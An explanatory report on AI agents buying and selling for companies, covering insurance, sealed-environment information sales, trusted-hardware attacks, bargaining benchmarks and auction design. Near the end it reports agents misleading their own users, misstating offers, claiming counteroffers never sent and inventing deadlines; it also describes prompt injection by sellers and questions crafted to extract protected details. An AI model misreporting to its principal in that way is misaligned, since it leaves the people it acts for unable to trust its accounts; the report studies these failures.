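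Suppose the small firm gives an agent $10,000 to exchange, and there is a 2% chance of losing it all. The premium needed to cover the expected loss is $200, before adding the underwriter's costs and profit. If the agent's owner deposits $4,000, the underwriter has only $6,000 at risk and that premium falls to $120.

This could help a weaker buyer a lot. An underwriter that insures thousands of jobs can study B's record and hire specialists to test B, which the small firm can't afford to do for one contract. If the underwriter misjudges B, it bears the loss instead of the small firm.

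*Quantifying Trust* also uses a simulation of buyers, agents and underwriters to explore the trade-offs between protecting users, attracting providers and getting people to adopt the system. The simulation takes the risks as given, so it can't show whether an underwriter could estimate them for a real agent, especially one that behaves well during testing.

Insurance also creates a way to cheat. Someone could secretly control both the client and the agent, move the $10,000 to another account of their own and report it as lost. They would forfeit the $4,000 collateral and receive $10,000 in compensation, a gain of $5,880 after the premium. The underwriter therefore needs to know who controls both sides, and someone it trusts has to decide whether the agent really failed.

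## How can a buyer inspect a secret before paying for it?

Judges, bonds and insurance help a buyer who has already received bad goods. It would be better to inspect the goods before paying, but it is hard to let a buyer inspect information without giving it away. Suppose the competitor has also developed a secret method for planning routes, and B offers it to the small firm. A can't tell what the method is worth without reading it, but once A has read it, the small firm can use it without paying.

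The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem, now called Arrow's paradox, in 1962. Ordinary escrow doesn't solve it, because a buyer who inspects information has already received it. If A can read the method before approving the payment, it can refuse to pay and keep what it learned, but if it has to pay first, it can't check what it's buying. Buyers who can't inspect will pay only for average quality, so sellers of better information leave the market and the average falls.

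The usual remedies only partly work. B could show a sample, but it would pick a good one. B could prove one property of the method without revealing the rest, but A would have to know which properties to ask about. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a buyer who gets proof that something lifts 10,000 pounds on little fuel, assumes it is a forklift, and finds it has bought an elephant. To enforce a non-disclosure agreement, the competitor would have to catch the small firm using the method and then prove it in court.

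*Paying to Know* (2026) proposes that sellers charge a tiny sum for each fact they disclose. An agent shopping for a used car might spend £3 to £5 to settle its main doubts. This suits a car sale because learning the facts doesn't give the buyer the car. But if the product is a route-planning method, the facts are what is being sold, so the buyer could stop paying as soon as it had the useful parts.

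### An agent that forgets

A person can't unread a secret, but a program can run on a machine that erases everything afterwards. Stephenson and colleagues build their proposal on this difference. The name NDAI combines "NDA", for non-disclosure agreement, with "AI". A sale of the method would go as follows:

1. The small firm gives A a spending cap, and the competitor gives B the method. Both agents run in a sealed environment that neither company can see into.
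2. B shows A the whole method.
3. The agents bargain, and each either accepts a price or leaves.
4. If both accept, the environment releases the method to the small firm and the money to the competitor. If either leaves or time runs out, it deletes everything.

In their model, the information is worth ω to the buyer, and a seller who keeps it earns only a fraction α of that. Without the sealed environment, the buyer can take whatever the seller reveals, so the seller reveals nothing and earns αω. Inside it, the agents split the gain from trade equally, which gives a price of

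P = αω + ½(ω − αω) = ω(1 + α)/2

If the method is worth $10,000 to the small firm and $2,000 to a competitor that keeps it, α is 0.2 and the price is $6,000. Each side gains $4,000. B has no reason to hold anything back, because the price rises with the value of what it shows. The main theorem is that full disclosure and a sale at this price are the only equilibrium if the environment is secure and the agents do exactly what their principals want. The equal split is an assumption, and B might get more if it bargained better.

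*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) describes a variant in which the buyer pays into escrow before inspecting the information and gets a refund only after forgetting it. The buyer can also require the seller to forget the secret, so that the seller can't sell it again. That would work only if the seller had no other copy, but the competitor surely has one.

### When the agent gets the price wrong

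Stephenson and colleagues also consider a buying agent whose offers are wrong by a random amount. B leaves without selling if A offers too little, and the spending cap limits the loss if A offers too much. Suppose a method is equally likely to be worth anything up to $10,000 and the seller's share is 60%. The cap is $6,000, the fair price for a method worth the full $10,000. The small firm then profits on average as long as A's errors stay within $6,000 in either direction, compared with $4,000 if there were no cap.

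If B were more capable than A, A's errors would all be overestimates. If B can make every method look like the best one, A always pays $6,000 for methods worth $5,000 on average, so the small firm loses an average of $1,000 per purchase. Stephenson and colleagues suggest correcting a known bias by instructing the agent to pay less. But the small firm would have to know how much B exaggerates, and B can change that from one sale to the next.

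### Two experiments

*Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) tested forgetful buyers in a simulated market called the Information Bazaar. Selling agents offered passages from 725 research papers. Each buying agent had a budget and one of 110 questions to answer. It read the passages on offer and forgot any it didn't buy.

In one test, a buyer chose among three passages, one of which was sure to answer the question. Llama 2 was about 18 percentage points more likely to buy only the right one when it could read the passages and not just their titles. The gain was 17 points for GPT-4 and 5 for GPT-3.5. In the full market, inspection also led to better answers for the same money. Without it, answers stopped improving once the buyer had spent about $50.

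As a buyer, GPT-3.5 often bought two rewordings of the same passage unless its instructions made it argue both sides first, and all three models tested as buyers favoured certain positions in the list of offers. A seller that knew about these tendencies could exploit them, but the sellers in this market didn't try and offered genuine passages at fixed prices. The simulation also handled the forgetting itself, and nobody tried to attack it.

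The seller's agent has to believe in the sealed environment too, or it will keep quiet. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, had ten newer models reply to an investor's questions about an invention. They used ten inventions and ran every combination five times under four conditions, for 2,000 runs in all. Another model scored how much each reply disclosed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything:

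| What the selling agent was told | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It is not in a sealed environment | 0.303 |
| It is in one | 0.445 |
| It is in one, and a security check passed | 0.468 |
| It is in one, but a security check failed | 0.091 |

None of the runs took place in a sealed environment, and the check was fake. An unsupported claim of security therefore did more to make the agents share information than the apparent proof did. The proof's effect also varied widely between models. When the check passed, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o's fell by 0.53.

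An agent that trusts an unverified claim that its environment is secure will reveal its secrets to anyone who makes that claim. Its principal should therefore have ordinary software verify the environment, and hand over the secret only if the check passes. Even then, the agent may be too cautious. In an earlier trial by Bottazzi and Park, agents playing the board game Diplomacy formed fewer and weaker alliances when they could negotiate under NDAI rules.

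### How a chip proves what it is running

The sealed environment is usually a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a processor that runs code its owner cannot read or change. It encrypts its memory and can prove which code it runs through *remote attestation*. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, describe the steps:

1. The small firm sends the chip a fresh random number.
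2. The chip computes a hash of the code it has loaded.
3. The chip signs the hash and the random number with a secret key that the hardware protects.
4. The small firm checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates and compares the hash with that of the code it approved.

The random number prevents the competitor from replaying an old proof. As with a contract host, both companies still have to read the program beforehand, in this case to confirm that it deletes everything if the negotiation fails. They also have to trust the chip maker. The protection slows AI models by less than 7%, according to benchmarks that Duddu and He cite.

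### Attacks on the hardware

In October 2025, researchers published *TEE.fail*, an attack on the protected environments of current Intel and AMD server chips that also undermines Nvidia's. The attacker attaches a small device to the computer's memory, which SecurityWeek says costs under $1,000. Schneier (2025) writes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attack takes three minutes and also requires control of the operating system. Two attacks from the month before, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on an older type of memory.

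The attack can extract the keys that sign attestations, even from a fully updated machine. Whoever has one of these keys can run the agreed program without protection and still produce a valid proof that it is protected, so A's check would pass while the competitor read everything.

Intel (2025) and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) both exclude physical attacks from the threats their products defend against, and AMD plans no fix. Schneier objects that physical access is exactly the threat trusted execution environments are supposed to guard against. Excluding it is tolerable for a company that rents machines in a guarded data centre, but not for one that sends its secrets to a machine in a rival's office.

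Physically guarding a server doesn't always help either. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack on AMD's older EPYC Milan server chips that extracted a root secret on which attestation relies.

### When the rival owns the machine

If the competitor owns the machine, it has all the access and time these attacks need, so A should trust a proof from that machine no more than the competitor's word. A should also reject any proof that doesn't show whose machine produced it, because the competitor could extract a key from its own computer and pretend to be running in a data centre.

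A cloud company can help by vouching for its machines. Intel notes that owners can show which machines they control by identifying the certificates they hold, and *Proof of Cloud* (2025) is about ways to assure customers that a protected machine is in a data centre. The data centre's security is then the only barrier to the attack, and *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* warns that an insider with brief access could still carry it out.

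Stephenson and colleagues estimate how valuable a secret can be before stealing it pays. They use the same calculation as for a bond, treating the secret's value as the gain from cheating and the thief's loss if caught as the bond. They also consider splitting the secret among several providers, so that thieves would need to collude. If any three of five cloud companies could reconstruct the secret, the estimated limit is about $1 billion, assuming each company would lose business worth $7.5 billion if caught. Stephenson and colleagues call their assumptions "somewhat ad hoc".

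For a single machine that a rival owns, the limit is much lower. Stephenson and colleagues put the chance of detecting a single breach at 0.5%. If the rival would lose $1 million when caught, a secret on its machine is safe only if it is worth less than about $5,000, so the $10,000 method is worth stealing. The chance of detection may be much smaller still if the rival attacks its own computer in private.

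### Computing on hidden data

*Secure multi-party computation* lets two sides calculate an answer from their private data without showing each other the data, and it needs no trusted hardware. In a common version, one side encrypts its own data and every step of the calculation. The other side gets the keys that match its own data, without revealing which keys it took, then works through the encrypted steps without seeing the intermediate values.

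Before buying the delivery records, for example, A could learn how many of the small firm's addresses appear in them without either company seeing the other's list. But this method wouldn't stop B from entering addresses it had invented.

The method is too slow for an AI model that has to read and judge a document. Duddu and He cite a system that needs about five minutes per token, or word fragment, for a small language model. At that rate, a 300-token assessment would take about 25 hours.

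### A shared AI model as the go-between

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing the two agents with one AI model that both sides trust. The two sides agree on the model, its exact instructions, the data it will accept and the answers it may give. The model could receive the route-planning method and a month of the small firm's delivery data, and answer only whether the method would have saved at least 10%.

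The model must keep nothing from one use to the next, information must leave only through agreed channels that both sides can verify, and the model must be trustworthy and good enough at the task. Shumailov and colleagues consider all three conditions only partly achievable so far. The guarantee also rests on judgement about the model, whereas cryptographic guarantees rest on proofs.

In the paper's test, Gemini 1.5 Flash checked whether colourings of 1,000 random networks followed a simple rule, and it was right only 35% of the time. It wrote correct code for the same check more often, so a shared model might be more reliable if it wrote a program for the environment to run. The test used a 2024 model, so it is a poor guide to what current models can do.

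Duddu and He built a working version in 2026 with small open models on Intel and Nvidia hardware. Their attackers wrote questions designed to extract protected details. Unprotected models leaked such details in 49% to 100% of answers. Special training, combined with a second model that checked each answer before release, reduced this to 4% or less. The check added about nine seconds per answer.

As with an AI evaluator, a persistent counterparty could still extract something by asking many questions. If each question independently has a 3% chance of working, at least one in 100 will work about 95% of the time. The environment should therefore limit the number of questions. It also runs on the same kinds of chips as before, so the physical attacks still apply.

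### A seller that misleads with the truth

Sealed inspection removes some of a stronger B's advantages. B can't collect the money and send nothing, and A sees the method itself instead of B's description. But A still has to judge what it reads, and B can prepare the material to influence A, by prompt injection or by leaving things out.

*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) shows that a seller can earn more by withholding information even when the buyer reasons perfectly. Suppose A thinks there is a 10% chance that a main road will close next month. B knows one fact that would raise A's estimate to 40% and another that would then lower it to 20%. By a standard measure of forecasting gains, the first fact alone looks worth log(40/10) to A, while the two together look worth only log(20/10), half as much. B therefore earns more by selling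 the first fact without mentioning the second.

Their remedy is to let other sellers sell information about B's offer. Before A buys the first fact, someone else can sell it the second, which A can inspect in the same way. A keeps what it buys at each stage to use in later decisions. They prove that a buyer who doesn't yet know what sellers will offer would prefer this procedure to any other in a broad class. The procedure needs a seller other than B who knows the missing fact, and there may be no such seller when the fact is a weakness of a secret method.

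Deletion can also destroy evidence of a lie. Under the NDAI rules, the principals receive the final agreement but not the conversation. If B told A that the method had worked in three cities and it hadn't, the small firm would have no record of the claim. A should make B put any important claim in the agreement.

### What a refusal gives away

The environment can delete the method, but both companies still learn whether A bought it. If the small firm told A to buy only a method worth more than $8,000, a refusal suggests this one is worth less. Even the offer may reveal too much. Stephenson and colleagues point out that during the Second World War, just learning that a controlled nuclear chain reaction was possible would have helped rival programmes.

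A dishonest buyer could learn far more from the timing. The small firm could tell A to leave after one minute if the method has a certain feature and after ten if it doesn't. In twenty visits, the firm could get twenty yes-or-no answers without buying anything, enough to tell about a million possibilities apart. B can prevent this by requiring the environment to announce every failed negotiation at the same time. Duddu and He close a similar leak by padding every answer to a fixed length, because longer answers take longer to produce. B could also charge for inspections. At $500 each, twenty inspections would cost as much as the method is worth.

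A seller also learns from a purchase that the buyer was willing to pay at least that price. Schlegel and Sun give an example that applies to monthly updates. Suppose a buyer values each of two updates equally, at some amount between $0 and $1,000 that the seller doesn't know. A seller that remembers the first sale charges $300, then raises the price to $600 if the buyer bought. A buyer who expects this will skip the first update unless it values each one at $600 or more, and the seller earns $450 on average. A seller that can prove it forgets its customers charges $500 each time and earns $500 on average. The buyer's average gain is $250 with the forgetful seller and $325 with the one that remembers, so A shouldn't assume that it benefits from a seller's promise to forget.

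## How much does a stronger agent gain by bargaining?

A swap can be perfectly safe and still be a bad deal. The small firm's limit of $4,000 and the competitor's limit of $2,000 leave the two agents $2,000 to divide. If A wins a share s of that range, the price is

$4,000 − s × $2,000

The price is $3,000 when s = 0.5 and $3,900 when s = 0.05. A weaker agent costs its principal the drop in s times the size of the range. Since 2025, several groups have tried to measure that drop by having AI models bargain with each other.

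### A market among colleagues

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real goods. In December 2025, the company let its Claude models trade for 69 employees in San Francisco who had volunteered, each with $100 to spend. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals in the company's chat system without consulting anyone.

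Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each volunteer had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. The volunteers later exchanged the goods traded in one of the all-Opus markets, but they learned which market was real only after answering a survey. The agents in that market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

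The same items were on offer in all four markets, so Anthropic could compare their prices. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was only $12. By these estimates, an item would cost $5.13 more if Opus sold it to Haiku than if Haiku sold it to Opus. One broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did, with the same two people trading both times. Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users.

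Telling an agent to bargain hard made no measurable difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic adjusted for that, the difference shrank to about $1 and was no longer statistically significant. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less than other buyers.

The volunteers were colleagues trading cheap things, some wanted to seem nice, and nobody tried to trick anyone's agent. Rival companies would push harder, so the gap between their agents might be wider. It might also be narrower, because the completed deals are not a random sample. If Opus was better at finding good opportunities, the price comparison overstates its haggling skill. Both models came from one company, which has since released stronger ones.

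### Errors that cost more than haggling

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models buy and sell cars, electronics and houses in a simulation based on real retail prices. Each model played both buyer and seller against every other model. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The buyer had one of five budgets, ranging from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost.

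OpenAI's o3 bargained best as both buyer and seller, and GPT-3.5 bargained worst. To measure the financial effect of such gaps, Zhu and colleagues matched a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, against three weaker ones. Compared with deals in which DeepSeek-R1 bargained with itself, weaker buyers paid about 2% more and weaker sellers received about 9.5% less. These are percentages of the price, so the percentage effect on profit is larger. A seller with a 20% margin that accepts 9.5% less loses nearly half its profit. The averages mostly reflect house sales, since the mean payment was around $1.4 million.

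Some agents also made errors that no competent negotiator would make. Zhu and colleagues describe four kinds:

- Agents broke their limits. Qwen2.5-7B went over budget in 11.8% of cases as a buyer and sold below cost in 7.9% as a seller. For o4-mini, a much better bargainer, the figures were 3.0% and 0.3%.
- Buyers paid more than the retail price. This often happened after a seller asked for the buyer's budget, the buyer revealed it, and the seller raised its price to match.
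- Buyers went on haggling after the seller had named its lowest price, until the negotiation reached its limit of 30 rounds.
- Buyers with large budgets settled too early. The average discount shrank as the budget grew, by nearly nine percentage points in all.

The small firm can prevent the first error by giving A a purse that holds no more than the firm's limit. It also has reason to tell A that the limit is lower than $4,000, say $3,000. A then can't reveal the higher figure and will probably bargain harder, but it will also walk away from a price of $3,200, which would have suited the firm.

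### Knowing what the other side wants

B might win a larger share by working out A's priorities. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, tested whether knowing the other side's priorities helps an agent negotiate. Two agents negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including the price, delivery date, warranty and interior. Each agent's score ran from 0 at its walk-away point to 1 for its ideal contract. In some negotiations, one or both agents received a ranked list of the other's priorities.

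Sellers did worse when they had a list of the buyer's priorities, even though a seller that knows the buyer badly wants a luxury interior should be able to charge for it. Their average score fell from 0.446 to 0.402, while the buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719. The agents' written reasoning shows that they understood the list, but sellers tended to give buyers what they wanted without asking for anything in return. Cosentino and colleagues then made both agents name a concession and a demand before every offer. This didn't produce more efficient contracts, and when both agents had the priority lists, the share of negotiations that failed rose from 13% to 20%.

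The final price followed the first price that anyone proposed and depended little on how much either side cared about price. Cosentino and colleagues didn't assign the opening prices at random, so this doesn't prove that a bolder opening would have changed the result. But *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) also found a strong correlation between opening offers and payoffs, using newer models and seven different games. The small firm can therefore give A an opening offer based on market prices instead of leaving A to respond to B's.

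*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) found that models also make poor use of bargaining power. Four small OpenAI models negotiated over a house worth $225,000 to the seller and $235,000 to the buyer. People given the same task typically settled at $230,000. Two of the models typically settled at $225,000, which left the seller with no gain. When the instructions gave one side a better alternative or more time, the models mostly ignored the advantage or responded to it inconsistently. The paper concludes that better models don't negotiate better, but four small models are weak evidence for that, and tests with a wider range of models contradict it.

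### Newer models against a scripted opponent

When two models bargain, a good result may reflect one side's skill or the other's weakness. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, avoid this problem by using a scripted counterparty with a hidden price limit, urgency and temperament. In their test, TERMS-Bench, 13 models each faced the same 1,800 negotiations. Some of the results were:

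| Agent | Closed a deal when one was possible | Share of the range won |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.694 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 0.606 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.522 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.189 |
| Simple rule, no AI | 99.9% | 0.387 |

With each offer, the simple rule moves 30% of the remaining distance to its limit. It beat GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, but not the newer models.

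Doubao closed slightly more deals than Opus, so a company that counted only completed deals would rank Doubao first. A would pay about $2,610 with Opus and $2,960 with Doubao if it won these shares of its $2,000 range. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) found a similar gap among 18 models that bought stock from simulated suppliers. Claude Opus 4.7 kept 81% of the range and Kimi K2.6 kept 60%, a difference of about $430 on A's range. Accepting the first quote would have kept 50%.

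Small gaps in performance add up over many trades. In a simulated business with 192 possible purchases, Claude Opus 4.6 made a profit of $68,592, compared with $48,776 for the best simple rule. GPT-4o-mini missed 80% of the available profit and lost money on about a third of the deals it closed. When Zhang and colleagues added running costs and carried the cash balance from one deal to the next, GPT-4o-mini went bankrupt in half its sessions, while the five strongest models never did.

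Like the informed sellers in the car experiment, these models made poor use of information. All 13 won less when the scripted counterparty's messages hinted honestly at its temperament. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that friendly messages led the agents to concede too much and messages that applied pressure unsettled them. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 the exact probabilities for the counterparty's hidden limit, urgency and temperament closed only 1% of the gap between its result and the best possible one.

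### When both sides are strong

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) compares AI bargaining with game theory's predictions. A seller makes goods for $30 each and a buyer resells them for $60. The two agents have up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether average demand will be 40 or 80 units. Each agent also has a stated patience, which determines how much of its profit it loses with each round of delay.

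The benchmark is a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, in which each side makes its best move given its beliefs and updates those beliefs rationally after each offer. Players in this equilibrium would agree after 1.25 rounds on average. The nine models in the main experiment, each bargaining with a copy of itself, took 2.98 rounds, but their contracts captured 95.4% of the possible joint profit before subtracting the cost of delay. They also divided the profit more evenly than players in the equilibrium would. With a patient seller and an impatient buyer, the buyer gets about 13% in the equilibrium, but the models playing the buyer got 40%. A side with a weak bargaining position therefore did much better than it would have against a perfectly rational opponent.

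Liang and Xu also paired GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5-mini. The buyer's share of the profit was:

| Buyer | GPT-5.2 sells | GPT-5-mini sells |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 35.2% | 41.9% |

A buyer that upgraded from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.2 gained 10.4 percentage points against the weaker seller but only 2.7 against the stronger one, which would be worth about $208 and $54 on A's $2,000 range. Zhu and colleagues also found that the choice of seller affected the price more than the choice of buyer. In Project Deal, however, a better model helped buyers and sellers about equally, so the seller's larger effect may depend on the type of negotiation.

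GPT-5.2 earned $931 when it sold to GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini earned $680 when it sold to GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 earned more partly by holding out longer as a seller.

General ability poorly predicted how models from different companies split the profit. Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27% when it sold to the flagships of OpenAI and Google. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took 67% when it bought from the other two companies' flagships. Liang and Xu therefore warn against concluding from Project Deal that the more capable model always gets the better terms.

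The agents' stated patience mattered far more than their ability. Patience accounted for 90% of the variation in the buyer's share that the experiment could explain, and ability for 8%, although all the factors together explained only about 15% of the total variation. A principal can set its agent's patience by changing one number in the instructions. Instructions had no effect in Project Deal, but "negotiate hard" mainly changes an agent's manner, while the patience setting changes how much it expects to lose by waiting. Both agents in this experiment knew each other's patience setting. Real rivals wouldn't, so B could pretend to be in no hurry.

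Loss-making deals were mostly a problem for older models. GPT-4o-mini offered or accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 36% of its negotiations, while the three flagship models never did so when bargaining with copies of themselves. But *Who Should Know What?* (2026) reports that the newer Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes tried to accept offers that would have lost it money, even though it had been given its own costs. Liang and Xu recommend using a program to check the profit before a weaker model signs anything, and this check takes so little computation that it can be used with any model.

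### Holding out with a weaker model

A small model can be hard to persuade to give up money. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,049 games among 15 agents, in which one agent held $100 and another asked for some of it. Which agent held the money explained 47% of the variation in the amount transferred, and which agent asked explained 2%. Without the most extreme agents, the figures were 22% and 4%.

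The holders that lost least usually refused the first request. Sadab and colleagues trained a small model to imitate two agents that almost never gave anything away, and its losses fell from 95% of the money to 1%. But training on thousands of persuasive conversations raised another model's losses from 12% to 84%. A company that trains an agent to sell should therefore test it before letting it hold a budget.

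The holder loses nothing by refusing in this game, because it gets nothing in return for its money. In a trade, A could lose a deal worth up to $2,000 to the small firm by refusing too often. A conventional program may judge when to stop refusing better than a small language model. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra et al., 2026) compared nine open language models with the two best purpose-built bargaining programs in a simulated freight market. The language models did significantly worse in 32 of 36 comparisons and significantly better in none. They were small enough to run on one workstation, so the result may not apply to the leading models. Still, the small firm could let a program set A's prices and use the language model only to read and write messages.

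### Would the small firm notice?

If A pays $3,500, the small firm still gains $500. The deal looks like a success because the firm doesn't know that the competitor would have accepted $2,000.

The volunteers in Project Deal had the same difficulty. They rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides, and the average was 4.05 for Opus's deals and 4.06 for Haiku's. Anthropic also showed people their results from all four markets without saying which model had represented them. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. Chance could easily produce that split, though with only 28 people a real preference could also go undetected. Anthropic could measure the price gap only because it had sold the same items several times with different agents, whereas someone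 who sells a bike once has no other sale to compare the price with.

The agent's own account of the negotiation may be unreliable. Pan and colleagues ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and compared agents that worked alone with agents that could consult a simulated user. Consulting the user raised payoffs by 13.7% on average, and a conversation before the negotiation was enough to produce about half of that gain. But in 14.3% of games, agents misled their own users. One reported an offer of $52 when the real offer was $48. Others claimed to have sent counteroffers that they hadn't sent, or invented deadlines to hurry the user into agreeing. These agents did no better or worse in the negotiation than others, so a good result doesn't show that the agent's report was honest. The small firm should check the record of offers instead of relying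 on A's summary.

The record shows what B offered but not what it would have accepted. The firm can judge B's price better by getting a quote from another seller. If a third company offers equally good records and updates for $2,600, the firm can see that $3,500 is too much and has no reason to pay B more than $2,600. The range then shrinks from $2,000 to $600, and a stronger agent that wins an extra 20% of it gains $120 instead of $400. Since the models in Shah and colleagues' experiment made poor use of their alternatives, the firm should lower A's spending limit to $2,600 rather than rely on A to use the other quote. If nobody else sells such records, the two companies can still agree on a pricing rule that leaves nothing to negotiate.

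## Which trading rules leave nothing for bargaining skill to win?

In *mechanism design*, a branch of economics, economists start from the result people want and look for rules that would produce it. A *mechanism* is a set of rules that determines who gets the goods and who pays what, based on what the participants say or do. The small firm wants rules under which an honest agent on a cheap model does as well as a clever agent on an expensive one.

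A rule is *strategy-proof* if no participant can gain by misstating what an item is worth to them, whatever the others do. Under such a rule, A only needs to know what the dataset is worth to the small firm. A has no reason to hide its limit, guess B's, or hold out for a better price.

### The second-price auction

Suppose the competitor auctions an exclusive licence to some data. Each bidder submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The licence is worth $4,000 to the small firm, $2,500 to a second company and $1,800 to a third. If all three agents bid honestly, the small firm wins and pays $2,500.

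A can't do better with a different bid. If it bids $3,000, it still wins and pays $2,500. If it bids $2,400, it loses the licence and the $1,500 it would have gained. The third company's agent could win by bidding $4,100, but it would pay $4,000 for something worth $1,800.

The same holds for any values. Let v be what the licence is worth to a bidder and m the highest bid among the others. The bidder gains v − m if it wins and nothing if it loses, so it wants to win exactly when v is greater than m. Bidding v achieves this, because the bid determines whether the bidder wins but not what it pays.

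A buyer can use the same rule to choose among sellers, as in Sharma's PACT draft. Suppose three companies could supply equally good records and updates, and would accept no less than $2,000, $2,600 and $3,400. The lowest bidder, B, wins and receives the second-lowest price, $2,600. B gains $600 because it can supply the data more cheaply than its rivals, and bargaining skill adds nothing to that.

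### Do language models bid honestly?

*Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) tested AI models in second-price auctions with three bidders, each of whom valued the item at between $0 and $49. Four older models bid below their true value on average, Claude 3.5 Haiku by $0.50 and Gemma 3 by $5.30. Four newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, missed their true value by an average of only 3 cents.

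The newer models were less reliable when the wording changed. One version described the payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids, which is the same rule, and Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70. It had often worked out the best bid for a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid. That bid is two thirds of the item's value when there are three bidders. The two GPT-5 models still bid correctly. An agent can therefore make expensive mistakes under a strategy-proof rule if its counterparty gets to explain the rule.

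Telling the older models that a bid determines whether they win, not what they pay, cut their average error from $3.20 to $1.95, while asking them to think about their opponents raised it from $3.16 to $3.93. They did much better in an *ascending auction*, where the price rises in small steps and each bidder only has to say whether it will stay in. Gemma's average shortfall fell from $5.30 to $0.30. This format is *obviously strategy-proof*, meaning that whenever an agent might abandon the honest strategy, the worst result of continuing is at least as good as the best result of abandoning it. If the price is $3,000 and A's limit is $4,000, A risks nothing by staying, since it can leave at any later step.

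*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) compared two models in a strategy-proof auction. One bid its exact value in all 30 trials, while the other usually bid close to its value but matched it exactly in only one. Every time, the item still went to the bidder who valued it most.

A bid close to the best one is usually good enough. Suppose A bids $3,600 instead of $4,000, and the highest rival bid is equally likely to be anything up to $5,000. The rival bid has an 8% chance of falling between $3,600 and $4,000, in which case A misses an average gain of $200. The mistake therefore costs the small firm $16 on average.

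Large errors are a bigger problem, and they are common in small models. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports the average error as a percentage of the average correct bid. In second-price auctions, it was 0.2% for GPT-5-mini, 3% to 10% for three older large models and 55% for Llama-3-8B. In first-price auctions, the three large models had errors of 24% to 28%. In ascending auctions, GPT-5-mini stated the right strategy but never completed the step-by-step procedure, so it produced no usable bids.

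The small firm can avoid all these errors because its best bid is its limit. An ordinary program can bid $4,000, or stay in an ascending auction until the price reaches $4,000, without using a language model.

### One buyer and one seller

An auction needs competing bidders, so if only the competitor has suitable records, the rule has to set a price from what A and B report.

One idea is to copy the second-price auction. A pays the lowest price that B says it would accept, and B receives the highest price that A says it would pay. Neither can change its own price by lying, so both report honestly. But if B would accept $2,000 and A would pay $4,000, A pays $2,000 and B receives $4,000, so someone else has to supply the other $2,000.

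Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that every rule has some such defect. No rule can meet all four of these requirements:

- Each side does best on average by reporting its true value, if the other side does the same.
- Neither side, knowing its own value, expects to lose by taking part.
- The good changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller, and only then.
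- The seller receives exactly what the buyer pays.

The theorem assumes that each side knows only its own value and cares only about its average gain. The seller's value v₁ lies between a₁ and b₁, and the buyer's value v₂ lies between a₂ and b₂. The two values are independent, every value within each range is possible, and the ranges overlap. Let F₁(t) and F₂(t) be the probabilities that the seller's and the buyer's values are at most t. Any rule that meets the first, third and fourth requirements then gives

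U₁(b₁) + U₂(a₂) = −∫ (1 − F₂(t)) F₁(t) dt < 0

where the integral runs from a₂ to b₁. U₁(b₁) is the expected gain of a seller with the highest possible value, and U₂(a₂) is that of a buyer with the lowest. Since the sum is negative, at least one of them expects to lose and will refuse to take part. The size of the integral is the smallest outside subsidy that would solve the problem.

The theorem also covers free negotiation. Whatever strategies two bargainers use, each could instead report its value to a program that plays the strategy on its behalf. If neither bargainer could gain by changing its strategy, neither could gain by lying to the program. Free bargaining therefore can't do better than the best rule under which neither side gains by lying, and even two perfectly rational agents will sometimes miss a deal that would have benefited both.

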